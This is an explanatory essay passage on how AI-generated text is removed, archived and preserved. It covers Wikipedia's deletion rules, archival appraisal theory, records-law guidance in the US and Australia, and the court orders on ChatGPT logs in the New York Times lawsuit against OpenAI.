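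There appears to be no public total for the pages deleted under these rules. The closest figures count suspected AI articles, whether or not editors deleted them. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors set to flag 1% of older pages, and they flagged about 5% of some 3,000 articles created in August 2024. Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings students and academics into Wikipedia, ran a detector on the 3,078 new articles created through its programmes since 2022, and it flagged 178 (5.8%), according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

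### The burden of proof

Under presumptive removal, editors who are certain or nearly certain that a machine wrote a passage can remove it without first finding a specific false statement. Anyone who adds or restores the passage has to show that it meets Wikipedia's standards. Wikipedia's information page on language models defends placing the burden of proof on them.

One premise of the argument is that AI text takes much longer to check than to generate. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the March ban, told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". A suspected bot named TomWikiAssist had written several articles earlier that month. If a chatbot takes a minute to write an article and a volunteer takes an hour to check it, someone can generate enough articles in 40 minutes to occupy a volunteer for a 40-hour week.

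A reviewer without time to check all of those 40 articles could still check ten at random. If no more than half of the 40 had serious errors, the chance of finding such errors in all ten would be less than 1 in 1,000, so finding them in all ten would be good evidence that most of the 40 have them. The guideline requires evidence about who or what wrote the edits, but not about their quality. A small sample would provide evidence of quality with little work.

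Whether to check the rest depends mostly on how many are bad. If a check takes *c* hours and a share *p* of the articles are unusable, a reviewer spends on average

*c*/(1 − *p*)

hours for each good article saved. With one-hour checks, that is 1.1 hours if a tenth of the articles are bad and 10 hours if nine-tenths are. In the second case, it would probably be quicker to write a new article. Nobody seems to have measured *p* for the edits that these rules cover. Wiki Education did warn in January 2026 that chatbot text often failed verification, meaning that the cited sources did not support it, which suggests that *p* is high for text that nobody has reviewed.

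Another premise is that errors in Wikipedia spread. Alex Lum, an administrator of the site, told Information Age that Google, voice assistants and AI models all rely on its articles, so a false claim generated by a chatbot could enter a "feedback loop". This is plausible, since models do learn false claims from fluent documents. However, the effect of language models on Wikipedia itself still looks small. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates it at about 1% in certain categories of article. The paper's simulations suggest that contaminated articles could inflate scores on translation tests and weaken systems that look up facts before answering.

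People's errors spread in the same way, so this premise supports removing any text that is likely to be false, whoever wrote it. It also supports removing it quickly, because deleting a paragraph after three years doesn't correct the models and websites that have already copied it.

The remaining premise is that editors can replace anything good that they remove. Wikipedia prohibits original research, so the facts in a sound article should all be in published sources, which another volunteer can use to rewrite it. According to the information page, language models do worse on obscure subjects. Removal is therefore most justified there, but it may take years to find a volunteer to write the replacement.

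Removal can also discard other editors' work. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* says editors commonly fix errors in AI text without knowing where they came from. For an article worth keeping, the guide offers alternatives to deletion, such as rewriting it or cutting it to a stub. Editors can also move an article less than 90 days old to a drafts area.

### Accusing the wrong editor

The argument holds only if editors have identified the right person. Lum said that many volunteers point to em dashes (long dashes) as evidence of AI, although Wikipedia's own style uses them. The clean-up guide tells editors to check when a suspect passage first appeared, because a search for typical chatbot phrases "startlingly often" turns up passages from before 2023, which people almost certainly wrote.

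Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models requires more than stylistic evidence before anyone sanctions an editor. Unlike the rules for speedy deletion, however, the guideline on presumptive removal doesn't list acceptable evidence, so editors at a noticeboard could in principle agree to remove text on style alone.

In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, one editor with 16 years' experience describes a wrongful accusation. The editor complained to the English edition's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, and both rejected the complaints. This is one side's account of a continuing dispute, and it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

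The clean-up guide cites research in which heavy chatbot users recognised AI articles about 90% of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. That is correct only if about half the pages the expert reads are machine-written. If 5% are, an expert who is right 90% of the time about both machine-written and human-written pages will rightly tag 45 pages out of 1,000 and wrongly tag 95.

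This is the best reason to look at an editor's history instead of judging isolated pages. Suppose a chatbot wrote 80% of a known AI user's recent edits. Out of 1,000 such edits, the same expert would correctly tag 720 and wrongly tag 20, so fewer than 3% of the tags would be wrong. Presumptive removal doesn't judge each edit, so it would also remove all 200 human edits unless their timing or pattern sets them apart. If editors have misjudged the person, they may remove a long run of entirely human work.

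### The German ban and the Foundation's strategy

The German edition acted a month before the English one. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that the German ban covers text that a language model has created or edited, on discussion pages as well as in articles. Editors may still use language models to correct spelling and grammar, and to translate or do research if a person checks the results. Repeat offenders can be blocked permanently, but only on very clear evidence.

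The German community was much more divided, voting 208 to 108 (65.8%) in favour of a ban in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. Some opponents argued that such a far-reaching rule should need a two-thirds majority, or 211 of the 316 votes. Critics also objected that nobody could enforce the ban without a reliable way to detect AI text. The English guideline on presumptive removal partly addresses this problem by letting editors act on a pattern across many edits when no single edit is conclusive.

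The Wikimedia Foundation's strategy is more permissive and doesn't exclude AI-generated content. Albon and Zia, in *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia's humans first* (2025), rule out replacing Wikipedia's human-curated knowledge with AI, but they want AI tools that remove technical barriers for volunteers. The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate and onboard newcomers* quotes the strategy's warning that investing in new content before moderation would "overwhelm the capacity of the editors", and its caveat that the balance may shift in time. Data Phoenix's *The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy focuses on supporting rather than replacing editors* notes that the Foundation also feared an AI-first approach would discourage its volunteers.

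The Foundation and the editors therefore share a concern about reviewers' time, and they might disagree less if models cited sources reliably. Some editors also object to machine-written text for a reason that better models wouldn't address. Barkeep49, an influential editor who welcomed the March ban, told Adair that it is important to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans".

### What remains after a deletion

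Deleting text from Wikipedia seldom destroys it. When an editor undoes a change to a live article, the version with that change stays in the page history, where anyone can read it. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing takes many of its examples from such versions, including a passage on the history of Kumba, Cameroon.

Under Wikipedia's deletion policy, deleting a whole article hides the current version and all previous ones from everyone except administrators, who can restore the article on request. Wikimedia publishes downloadable copies of the encyclopedia's text, called dumps. Some contain only current articles, and others include the full page histories.

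| Where someone might look | Text undone in a live article | Text of a deleted article |
|---|---|---|
| Public site | In the page history | Missing |
| Administrators' view | Available | Available |
| Later dump of current articles | Missing | Missing |
| Later dump with full histories | Available | Missing |
| Dump or web crawl from before the removal | Available if the copy includes it | Available if the copy includes it |

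A new dump of current articles contains neither kind of text, so removing the text from Wikipedia also excludes it from the training data of a developer who uses that dump. A developer who uses an older dump, or a website that copied the article, may still train on the removed text.

An undone edit is more useful to historians than a deleted article. They can still read the edit in its original place, and the note beside its removal should link to the discussion of why editors suspected AI. Researchers could also search page histories for that link to collect suspected machine text. When an article is deleted, the public discussion usually survives without the text it was about.

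An outside copy might replace the deleted text, but only if somebody made it before the deletion. If an archive saves Wikipedia once a month, it has about a 1 in 6 chance of saving an article that lasts five days, and about a 1 in 700 chance of saving one that an administrator deletes within an hour.

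## What archives should keep

A deleted page survives only if it was copied first, often by an archive. No archive can copy everything, so archivists have to decide which material is worth keeping long term. They call this decision appraisal, and they debated it long before chatbots existed.

### Whether archivists should select at all

The best-known argument about what archives should keep was between Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist, and Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives. Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, points out that both men were reacting to too much paper. The First World War produced about as many British government records as the Public Record Office already held. The US government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in its entire earlier history.

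Jenkinson thought that archivists should not choose which records to keep. In his view, old records are good evidence because the people who made them kept them for their own purposes, without thinking of historians. If an archivist keeps whatever looks important and destroys the rest, the collection starts to reflect the archivist's opinions. Jenkinson also doubted that anyone could predict what future historians would find useful. He left it to the office that created the records to decide what to destroy before the archive received them.

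Schellenberg replied that no government could afford to keep everything, and that scholars would never find their way through it. He wanted archivists to select records for their value to people other than their creators. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956), he distinguished two kinds of value. Records have evidential value if they show how an organisation was set up and worked, and informational value if they contain facts about the people, places and events it dealt with. He thought archives should keep records with evidential value even if nobody could foresee a use for them.

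Schellenberg proposed judging informational value by uniqueness (whether the same facts are available elsewhere), form (how concentrated and usable the facts are) and importance. He admitted that judging importance was guesswork, so he advised archivists to apply the other two tests first.

Suppose a town council uses a chatbot to answer questions about parking fines. The answers have little informational value if they repeat the council's website. They still have evidential value, even when wrong, because they show how the council treated its residents. A single content farm article about pickup trucks would fail the uniqueness test, but a large batch of such articles could show how content farms worked.

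Jenkinson's approach is harder to apply to the web, where an archive copies a page before the page's owner has decided whether to keep it. The archive also has to select which sites to visit and how often.

### Authentic records of false statements

To an archivist, a record is authentic if it comes from the person, place and time given for it and nobody has altered it since, even if its contents are false. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* published extracts from forged diaries that it believed were Adolf Hitler's. *How should the information profession respond to generative artificial intelligence (GenAI)?* (Lueg, Nichols and Twidale, 2026) uses the diaries as an example of why provenance matters, since they had almost no historical value once they were known not to be Hitler's. But they are authentic as the forger's work, and a historian of fraud would want to see the originals.

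A web page of facts invented by a chatbot can still be an authentic record. If an archive copied the page in March 2025 and has not changed it, the copy shows what the site showed its readers that month. Deleting the copy or correcting its mistakes would destroy evidence of the deception.

A catalogue entry that describes a page as an article by a named travel writer would mislead researchers if the writer never existed. "Published under the name of" would be accurate. If a detector flagged the page, the entry should give the detector's name, version and date, so that a later archivist can run a better one and correct the label.

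### Preserving the web from before chatbots

John Graham-Cumming, a programmer and Cloudflare board member, compares writing from before ChatGPT to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Later steel picked up traces of radioactive fallout, so people who built sensitive radiation detectors looked for older metal, some of it from sunken ships. Graham-Cumming's website points readers to collections such as a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025) recommends that publishers preserve their old archives before anyone knows all their uses, partly because publishers might be able to license the material.

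Text from before chatbots has been compared to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is valued for its low radioactivity. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a laboratory that melts down old steel uses it up, while many researchers can use the same copy of Wikipedia. A few well-kept copies of the old web would therefore be enough. People also still write without chatbots, although it is harder to certify that their new work is human-written.

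A rule to keep everything from before 2022 would have precedents. Schellenberg lists dates before which archivists proposed to keep all surviving records: 1700 in Germany, 1750 in England, 1830 in France and 1861 in Italy. The US National Archives kept almost everything from before the Civil War. Archivists favored keeping these records because few other sources survived from those periods.

Pages from 2021 are still plentiful but disappearing quickly. The Internet Archive cites a Pew study which found that about a quarter of pages sampled from the decade up to 2023 were gone from the live web. It reports that its own collection has saved roughly 15% of the missing pages, or about four of every 100 sampled.

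An archive that stopped at 2022 would be useless for studying later years. A historian who wants to know how people in 2025 learned about their illnesses will need the chatbot answers and machine-written health pages they read. Anthea Seles, the university archivist at McGill, also treats AI systems themselves as records in her slides for a 2025 symposium (Seles, 2025, in *Documentary Heritage and AI*). She argues that archivists need to preserve these systems because governments and companies use them to make decisions about people's lives.

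An archive can preserve both the older, mostly human-written web and chatbot output if it records when it copied each page, because researchers can then apply their own date cut-off. The two aims compete mainly for money, and the older web probably needs less of it, since large collections from before 2022 already exist and mainly need maintenance and spare copies. Chatbot output is much less likely to survive unless someone deliberately saves it, particularly in private conversations that crawlers cannot reach.

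### What archives do now

The National Library of Australia has unintentionally collected chatbot spam. Its crawler copies sites on the .au domain (National Library of Australia, *Archived websites*, 2025), under a law that has covered digital publications since 2016. Crikey's *Australia's Internet Archive Is Being Filled with AI-Generated Spam* (2024) reports that searches of the archive for phrases such as "As an AI language model" returned hundreds of results. Some pages quoted a chatbot openly, but many looked like undisclosed chatbot spam, including an article about pickup trucks on a wedding planner's website. Site owners can delete such phrases, so the real number of chatbot-written pages must be higher.

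The library told Crikey that its role is to collect publications "without making any judgement on content", and that researchers can apply their own standards. That is close to Jenkinson's position. Kieran Hegarty, who studies automated decision-making, agreed that the aim is a full record, but warned that a growing volume of AI text might force the library to reconsider because of cost. The library's yearly collection grew from 261 megabytes in 1995 to 151 terabytes in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period, so chatbots can't have caused much of the growth.

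The Internet Archive also collects machine-written pages, as a sample by Dolezal and colleagues shows. It has saved a great deal of human writing that might otherwise have vanished. Internet Archive's *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism* reports that more than 250,000 articles from the online magazine *Salon* were available in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages, when *Salon* announced in 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. The organisation is stricter in a film contest it runs, where it wants "a human-made work of art" and asks entrants to explain any use of AI.

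Topfoto, a British picture archive with millions of photographs and illustrations, refuses synthetic images. Flora Smith, its managing partner, explained the policy at a webinar held by EUscreen, a network of European audiovisual archives. According to the webinar report, people generate an estimated 34 million synthetic images a day, so an archive that accepted even a small share would soon hold more of them than photographs. Topfoto's clients expect its pictures to show real events, so the policy is sensible for Topfoto. But if every picture archive did the same, historians would have trouble studying synthetic images.

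Broadcasters can't easily refuse synthetic material because it arrives inside their own programmes. In EUscreen's *Implementing Responsible AI in Archival Practice* (2026), Montse Bailac and Montse Fortino report that one archive already holds colourised film of the Spanish Civil War, moving versions of historical photographs, re-creations of events that nobody filmed, and automatic subtitles. The colourised film is an authentic record of a recent programme but a poor guide to the real colours of the 1930s, so the archive also needs the black-and-white original.

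Bailac and Fortino describe several ways to mark this material:

- a note on the whole programme
- a mark in the description of each shot
- an announcement on screen or in the voice-over
- a field in the catalogue
- a tag on AI-generated music.

Many AI images in the archive have no mark. For some altered pictures, the only notice is in the voice-over, so an editor who reuses the clip without sound loses the warning. A mark on each shot would prevent that, but Bailac and Fortino warn that identifying AI material by hand is slow, incomplete and prone to error. They also ask what should count as AI-generated when every production tool will soon include AI.

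Archives are starting to develop shared methods. The Trust in Archives Initiative's *AI Toolkit for Archives* (first version April 2026) offers questions for checking whether material is authentic, a common vocabulary for AI-generated and AI-altered items, and guidance on licensing. A common vocabulary would help most when archives exchange material, since "AI-assisted" could mean anything from cleaning up a recording to cloning a singer's voice.

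### The only copy of a million unread pages

Suppose a content farm closes down, and an archive has the only copy of its million pages. A chatbot wrote all of them, and nobody has ever read them. The case for keeping them is that nobody knows what future researchers will need, nobody can undo a deletion, and storage is cheap.

Storing a collection of one million pages is cheap. If the text of each page takes up 5 kilobytes, the whole collection is 5 gigabytes. With images and page code, at 2 megabytes a page, it is 2 terabytes. At $25 per terabyte per month, the text would cost $1.50 a year to store and the full pages $600. Paying someone to read the pages and decide which to keep would cost far more. At one minute a page, it would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

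But an archive that accepted a thousand collections like this would pay $600,000 a year to store the full pages, not counting backups or staff. It could spend that money on saving local newspapers instead. We can't choose between them on the grounds that future uses are unknown, because that is true of the newspapers too.

Schellenberg's uniqueness test is more helpful. If the facts on the pages are true, they are almost certainly available elsewhere. The collection's unique value is as evidence of which subjects the content farm covered, how often it repeated itself and how many of its claims were false. This is evidence about the pages as a group, and Schellenberg accepted statistical sampling for studies of that kind.

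A random sample of 10,000 pages would be enough to estimate the share with a given trait to within about one percentage point, 19 times out of 20. It would be much less useful for finding rare pages. If 50 of the million pages promoted a fake cancer cure, the chance that the sample missed all 50 would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The archive would have to keep about 58,000 pages for a 95% chance of including at least one.

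Random sampling also partly answers Jenkinson's objection, because an archivist who selects pages at random can't favour those that look important. But it doesn't preserve the links between pages. An archive could sample groups of linked pages instead, though it would need more pages for the same precision.

Privacy is a better reason to delete some of the pages. A chatbot may have made up a crime and attributed it to a real person, and nobody has read the pages to check. An archive can reduce the risk of harm by closing the collection to the public for some decades and letting only approved researchers search it. A data breach could still expose the pages, so if somebody finds a harmful page with little value as evidence, it may be right to delete that page, but not the other 999,999 because of it.

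Schellenberg's worry about finding material matters less now that a computer can search every word of a collection. The danger today is that machine text will crowd out other search results. Crikey notes a similar concern about AI-written books in Google Books, which linguists use to study how language changes. Keeping the content farm's pages in a separate, labelled index would mostly prevent this crowding.

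For a single collection, the archive should probably keep all the text, since it costs so little, and a sample of the full pages. Keeping the text of a thousand such collections would still cost only $1,500 a year, but the archive would have to be far more selective about images and page code. It should also make a second copy of whatever it keeps, because records can be destroyed even when nobody has judged them worthless. German bombs, for example, destroyed 60% of the First World War records that had prompted Jenkinson to write his manual.

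### Keeping the prompt and the model version

A saved output may mean little without a record of how it was produced. Suppose an archive holds a chatbot's poem in praise of a dictator. The poem is evidence of something strange in the model if the user asked for a poem about spring, but if a teacher asked for an example of propaganda, it shows only that the model followed the request.

The necessary context depends on what a researcher wants to know.

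| Question | What the archive needs to keep |
|---|---|
| What did readers see? | The page as displayed, its address and the date of the copy |
| Did the user or the model choose this opinion? | The prompt, the earlier conversation, any hidden instructions and later human edits |
| Was this output typical of the model? | The exact model version, its settings and other answers to the same prompt |
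| Why did an agency make this decision? | All of the above, the data supplied to the model, and the agency's rules for using it |

A product name such as ChatGPT is not enough to identify the model, because OpenAI has often changed the model behind it. Site owners rarely publish the prompt or the model version, so the archive can't obtain them for most web pages. It can still answer the question in the first row, which matters most for a history of the web.

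Seles lists what archivists may need in order to preserve an AI system: training data, logs, training settings, policies and information from the vendor. She warns that all this takes a lot of storage. Training data would take up much of it. A model with 12 billion parameters takes up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, 2,500 times as much. An archive with a limited budget could therefore keep the model and a good description of its training data.

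A researcher with a working copy of the model could run an old prompt a hundred times and see how unusual the saved answer was. Companies that only sell access to their models rarely share copies. For those models, an archive would have to collect answers to a standard set of prompts before the company withdraws the model.

### How fear of AI training is closing the archive

Some publishers now block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that 382 news sites, 342 of them local, barred at least one of the Archive's crawlers in their robots.txt files in May 2026, up from 241 sites in January. Many belong to large American chains such as USA Today Co. and McClatchy, but heise online's *Fighting AI training* also names *El País* and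 *Le Monde*.

The rise is probably real, but the figures may exaggerate it. Between the two counts, Deck and Tameez added crawler names to their search and checked some extra sites by hand. They also counted blocks on a crawler that the Internet Archive says it doesn't use, so sites that block only that crawler may still be open to the archive.

The *New York Times* blocks the Internet Archive's crawlers. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* explains that the *Guardian* has filtered its article pages out of the Wayback Machine but left its regional homepages there, so historians will be able to see some of its headlines but not the stories. A search there for the *Des Moines Register* returns a message that the site is excluded, so its older pages are unavailable too.

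No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Mark Graham, who directs the service, calls the fear of such copying understandable but unfounded, and says his team limits and monitors bulk access. "Unfounded" seems too strong, since a publisher can't easily tell who copied its work from someone else's server. But the publishers are accepting a definite loss to the historical record to prevent a harm that none of them has documented.

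A publisher's own archive cannot fully replace an outside copy. Fortune (2026) points out that an outside copy lets readers hold an outlet to account when it revises a story after publication. Publishers also close, as *Salon* did, and may not preserve their old work when they do.

Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, warns that historians studying 2025 will have content farms but not the *New York Times*. Content farms have little reason to block archives, so blocking by other publishers could change what an archive collects even if the web stays the same. Suppose 24 of every 100 news pages about a region contain machine text, and the owners of half the other 76 block the archive. The archive can then collect 62 pages, and the machine-written share rises from 24% to 39%.

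AI training also harms archives through the bots that gather its data. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025), a survey of dozens of museums, libraries and archives, describes how these bots strain the institutions' servers. Archives that spend money on keeping their collections online under that load have less to spend on adding to them.

Publishers could prevent most of the loss by separating preservation from access. A commenter on Masnick's article suggested that they send the Internet Archive a private feed under embargo, so that it can store every article now and open the collection to researchers later. AI companies could not scrape the collection during the embargo. However, publishers would have to trust the archive's security, and journalists who rely on the Wayback Machine would have to wait for access. Newsrooms can also learn to preserve their own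 work. The Internet Archive and two journalism organisations have begun a programme that aims to train 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

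## Legal duties to keep or delete AI outputs

An archive can usually choose what to keep, but a government agency or a company facing a lawsuit often can't. Either may have to keep chatbot output it no longer needs, or delete a conversation that someone else would like to read. These duties depend mostly on how people used the output and who has a claim on it.

### When an output becomes a government record

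The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applies that existing law to chatbot answers, prompts and training data. Fischer (2026), the acting chief records officer, sent it to federal agencies on 21 August as memorandum AC 11.2026.

Under the Act, recorded information is a federal record only if an agency made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business, and preserved it, or has good reason to, as evidence of the government's activities or for the information it contains. These two reasons for preservation resemble Schellenberg's evidential and informational value.

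Using a chatbot does not by itself create a record. An agency has not necessarily "received" an answer that stays on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers until someone saves it in an agency system and uses it for official work. Whether an output is a record depends on circumstances such as whether staff circulated it, relied on it in a decision or need it to meet a legal obligation. The memo gives no formula for weighing these circumstances, and each agency is mainly responsible for its own judgements.

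If an official uses a chatbot's summary of a meeting about bridge repairs only to refresh her memory, the summary is probably not a record, and she can delete it without permission.

If an agency employee sends an AI-generated meeting summary to her colleagues, it is probably a record, but perhaps a short-lived one. A record is "transitory" if the agency needs it for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation, and staff can destroy it when they no longer need it. If a colleague uses the summary to write the formal minutes, it is "intermediary", and staff can destroy it once the minutes are written.

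If the committee adopts the summary as its official minutes, the agency has to keep it for as long as it would keep minutes that a person wrote.

In the first case, if the official closes the bridge because of what she read, she should probably keep the summary, since reliance in a decision counts towards record status even if nobody else saw it. She might not know she needs to keep it when she first reads it, and a chatbot that automatically deletes old conversations could destroy it before she finds out. In a similar example from the memo, a log of an employee's chatbot use becomes a record when the security department captures it for an investigation. That can happen only if the log still exists, so agencies have a reason to set a waiting period before automatic deletion.

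An agency can destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The general schedules, which apply to all agencies, do not yet cover data that an agency manages separately only to train AI. An agency that copies its letters to train a model therefore needs its own approved schedule before it can destroy the copies. Purchased data that the agency must return to the seller after training is probably not a record, so it would not need a schedule.

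### The Australian approach

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* uses a broader definition, under which all AI-generated content that a government agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record. The agency decides how long to keep it based on its value, the risks involved and any legal requirements. Staff can destroy low-value material as a "normal administrative practice" when they no longer need it, unless an official retention rule covers it.

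| What happens to the summary | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| An official reads and discards it | Probably not a record; she can delete it | A record, but she can usually destroy it as normal administrative practice |
| She circulates it to colleagues | Probably a record; the agency needs an approved schedule to destroy it | A record; the agency keeps it if it supports an important decision or a high-risk matter |
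| A committee adopts it as the minutes | A record, with the same retention period as other minutes | The same, with a note if nobody has checked it |

The two systems will often lead to the same result for routine meetings. The Australian archives say, for example, that staff can destroy a draft transcript from Microsoft 365 Copilot after they have accepted and filed the formal minutes.

For important decisions, the Australian advice says an agency may need to keep the prompts and source documents as well as the output. If it can't capture them, it should consider whether AI is suitable for the task at all. If it files a transcript that nobody has reviewed, it should label the text as AI-generated and unconfirmed in the title or notes, so that later readers don't mistake it for minutes taken by a person.

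The Australian definition seems safer, because a summary is still a record even if an official misjudges its importance. The American definition saves staff from applying records rules to every unused answer, but both definitions depend on busy people recognising which outputs matter.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copying its articles to build ChatGPT, and other news organisations brought similar cases. ChatGPT's logs could show how often it repeated those articles to users. A company that is sued normally has to suspend routine deletion of relevant material, but the two sides disagreed about whether this duty covered billions of private conversations.

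In January 2025 the news organisations asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep all its logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company still hadn't said whether it would. On 13 May, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user or a privacy law required the deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

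According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most customers who use OpenAI's models through their own software. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with an agreement that OpenAI keeps none of their data.

OpenAI argued that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it had kept. On 16 May Wang declined to change the order. She cited a hypothetical she had described in January, in which a user gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did that, the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it was.

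A larger sample of the remaining chats would not correct this bias. Suppose users delete 5% of chats, and ChatGPT repeats a news article in 1 of every 10,000 chats they keep but 10 of every 10,000 they delete. The overall rate is 1.45 per 10,000, so anyone who studies only the kept chats will underestimate it by about 31%.

But a sample of deleted chats is enough to find out whether they differ from the rest. In this example, a sample of 100,000 would include about 100 that repeat an article, compared with about 10 if there were no difference. Wang invited both sides to propose a way to compare deleted chats with the others, and later ordered a sampling exercise. The public copy of the plaintiffs' later motion omits the results of that exercise, so it is hard to judge how much evidence the deleted chats contained.

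OpenAI took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. It argued in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people without evidence to justify it. Stein left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

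The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved their terms on 9 October 2025 in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*. OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September, but it still had to keep most of the chats it had already set aside and continue saving new ones from accounts linked to 89 web domains. The plaintiffs chose these domains, most of which belong to little-known news sites, presumably because they suspected the sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite the plaintiffs' articles.

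### The order to hand over 20 million chats

Producing a chat as evidence gives the other side a copy, while preserving it only requires OpenAI to keep it. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. The parties then disagreed over whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from the 20 million chats and produce them all.

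OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of these chats had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's outputs copied the plaintiffs' work, and said the plaintiffs conceded this. That leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant chats. But a sample used to estimate how often ChatGPT copies articles also has to include chats in which it doesn't.

The same arithmetic supports OpenAI's preference for a smaller sample. If a random sample of 20 million chats contained 2,000 relevant ones, the estimated rate would be within about 4% of the true rate 95% of the time. A sample of 120 million would bring that to about 2%, which is a small improvement given that it would include six times as many private conversations.

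Wang concluded that OpenAI had not explained why users needed protection beyond de-identification and the existing limits on who could see the evidence. She also noted that a California court had ordered Anthropic to hand over a full sample of 5 million records in a case brought by music publishers.

Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found that the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the limits on access protected those interests well enough. OpenAI held tens of billions of chats, so each had at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection.

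Stein also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. This argument has some force for the people who typed the messages, but much less for a patient, spouse or employee whom someone else described to the chatbot.

De-identification can also destroy evidence. News Plaintiffs (2026) report that OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable". A week later, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

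### A further 88 million chats and the sanctions dispute

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her instruction that the parties agree on a way to de-identify them. The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They could therefore show how ChatGPT behaved without the filter.

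Wang put off a decision on sanctions in the same order. The plaintiffs filed a full motion on 9 July, alleging that OpenAI had deleted billions of chats since the lawsuit began and had continued after the preservation order. They also accuse it of hiding tools that could search its logs for their articles. They want the court to:

- bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats
- find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, substantial copying
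- tell the jury about that finding
- make OpenAI pay some of their costs.

These are one side's allegations, and the public copy of the motion leaves out much of the testimony behind them. The plaintiffs also group deletion with compression, which packs old logs into a smaller form that nobody can search directly. Compressed logs still exist, and OpenAI had to unpack some of them to make the 20-million-chat sample, but deletion is more serious because it is permanent. The plaintiffs say OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats in the sample because it had deleted the originals while the preservation order was in force.

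OpenAI opposed the motion in August, accusing the plaintiffs of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and saying it had spent millions of dollars on producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). There appears to be no ruling on the motion yet. The judge had also not decided the main question of fair use by 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

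### Cost and the right to erasure

The court gave cost less weight when the logs were central to the case. In September 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for the *New York Times*'s logs from an internal tool based on ChatGPT. *Magistrate Judge Won't Order Production Of NYT's AI Chat Usage* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge refused because the logs were irrelevant to the fair use defence and would take three months and nearly $1 million to review and produce. OpenAI's logs were also expensive to produce, but they could show whether ChatGPT had copied the articles.

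Data-protection law had little effect on Wang's original preservation order, which applied to chats from anywhere, even those that a privacy law required OpenAI to delete. It had more effect on the agreement that ended the order. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. It is less clear how far that exception covers a lawsuit in another country.

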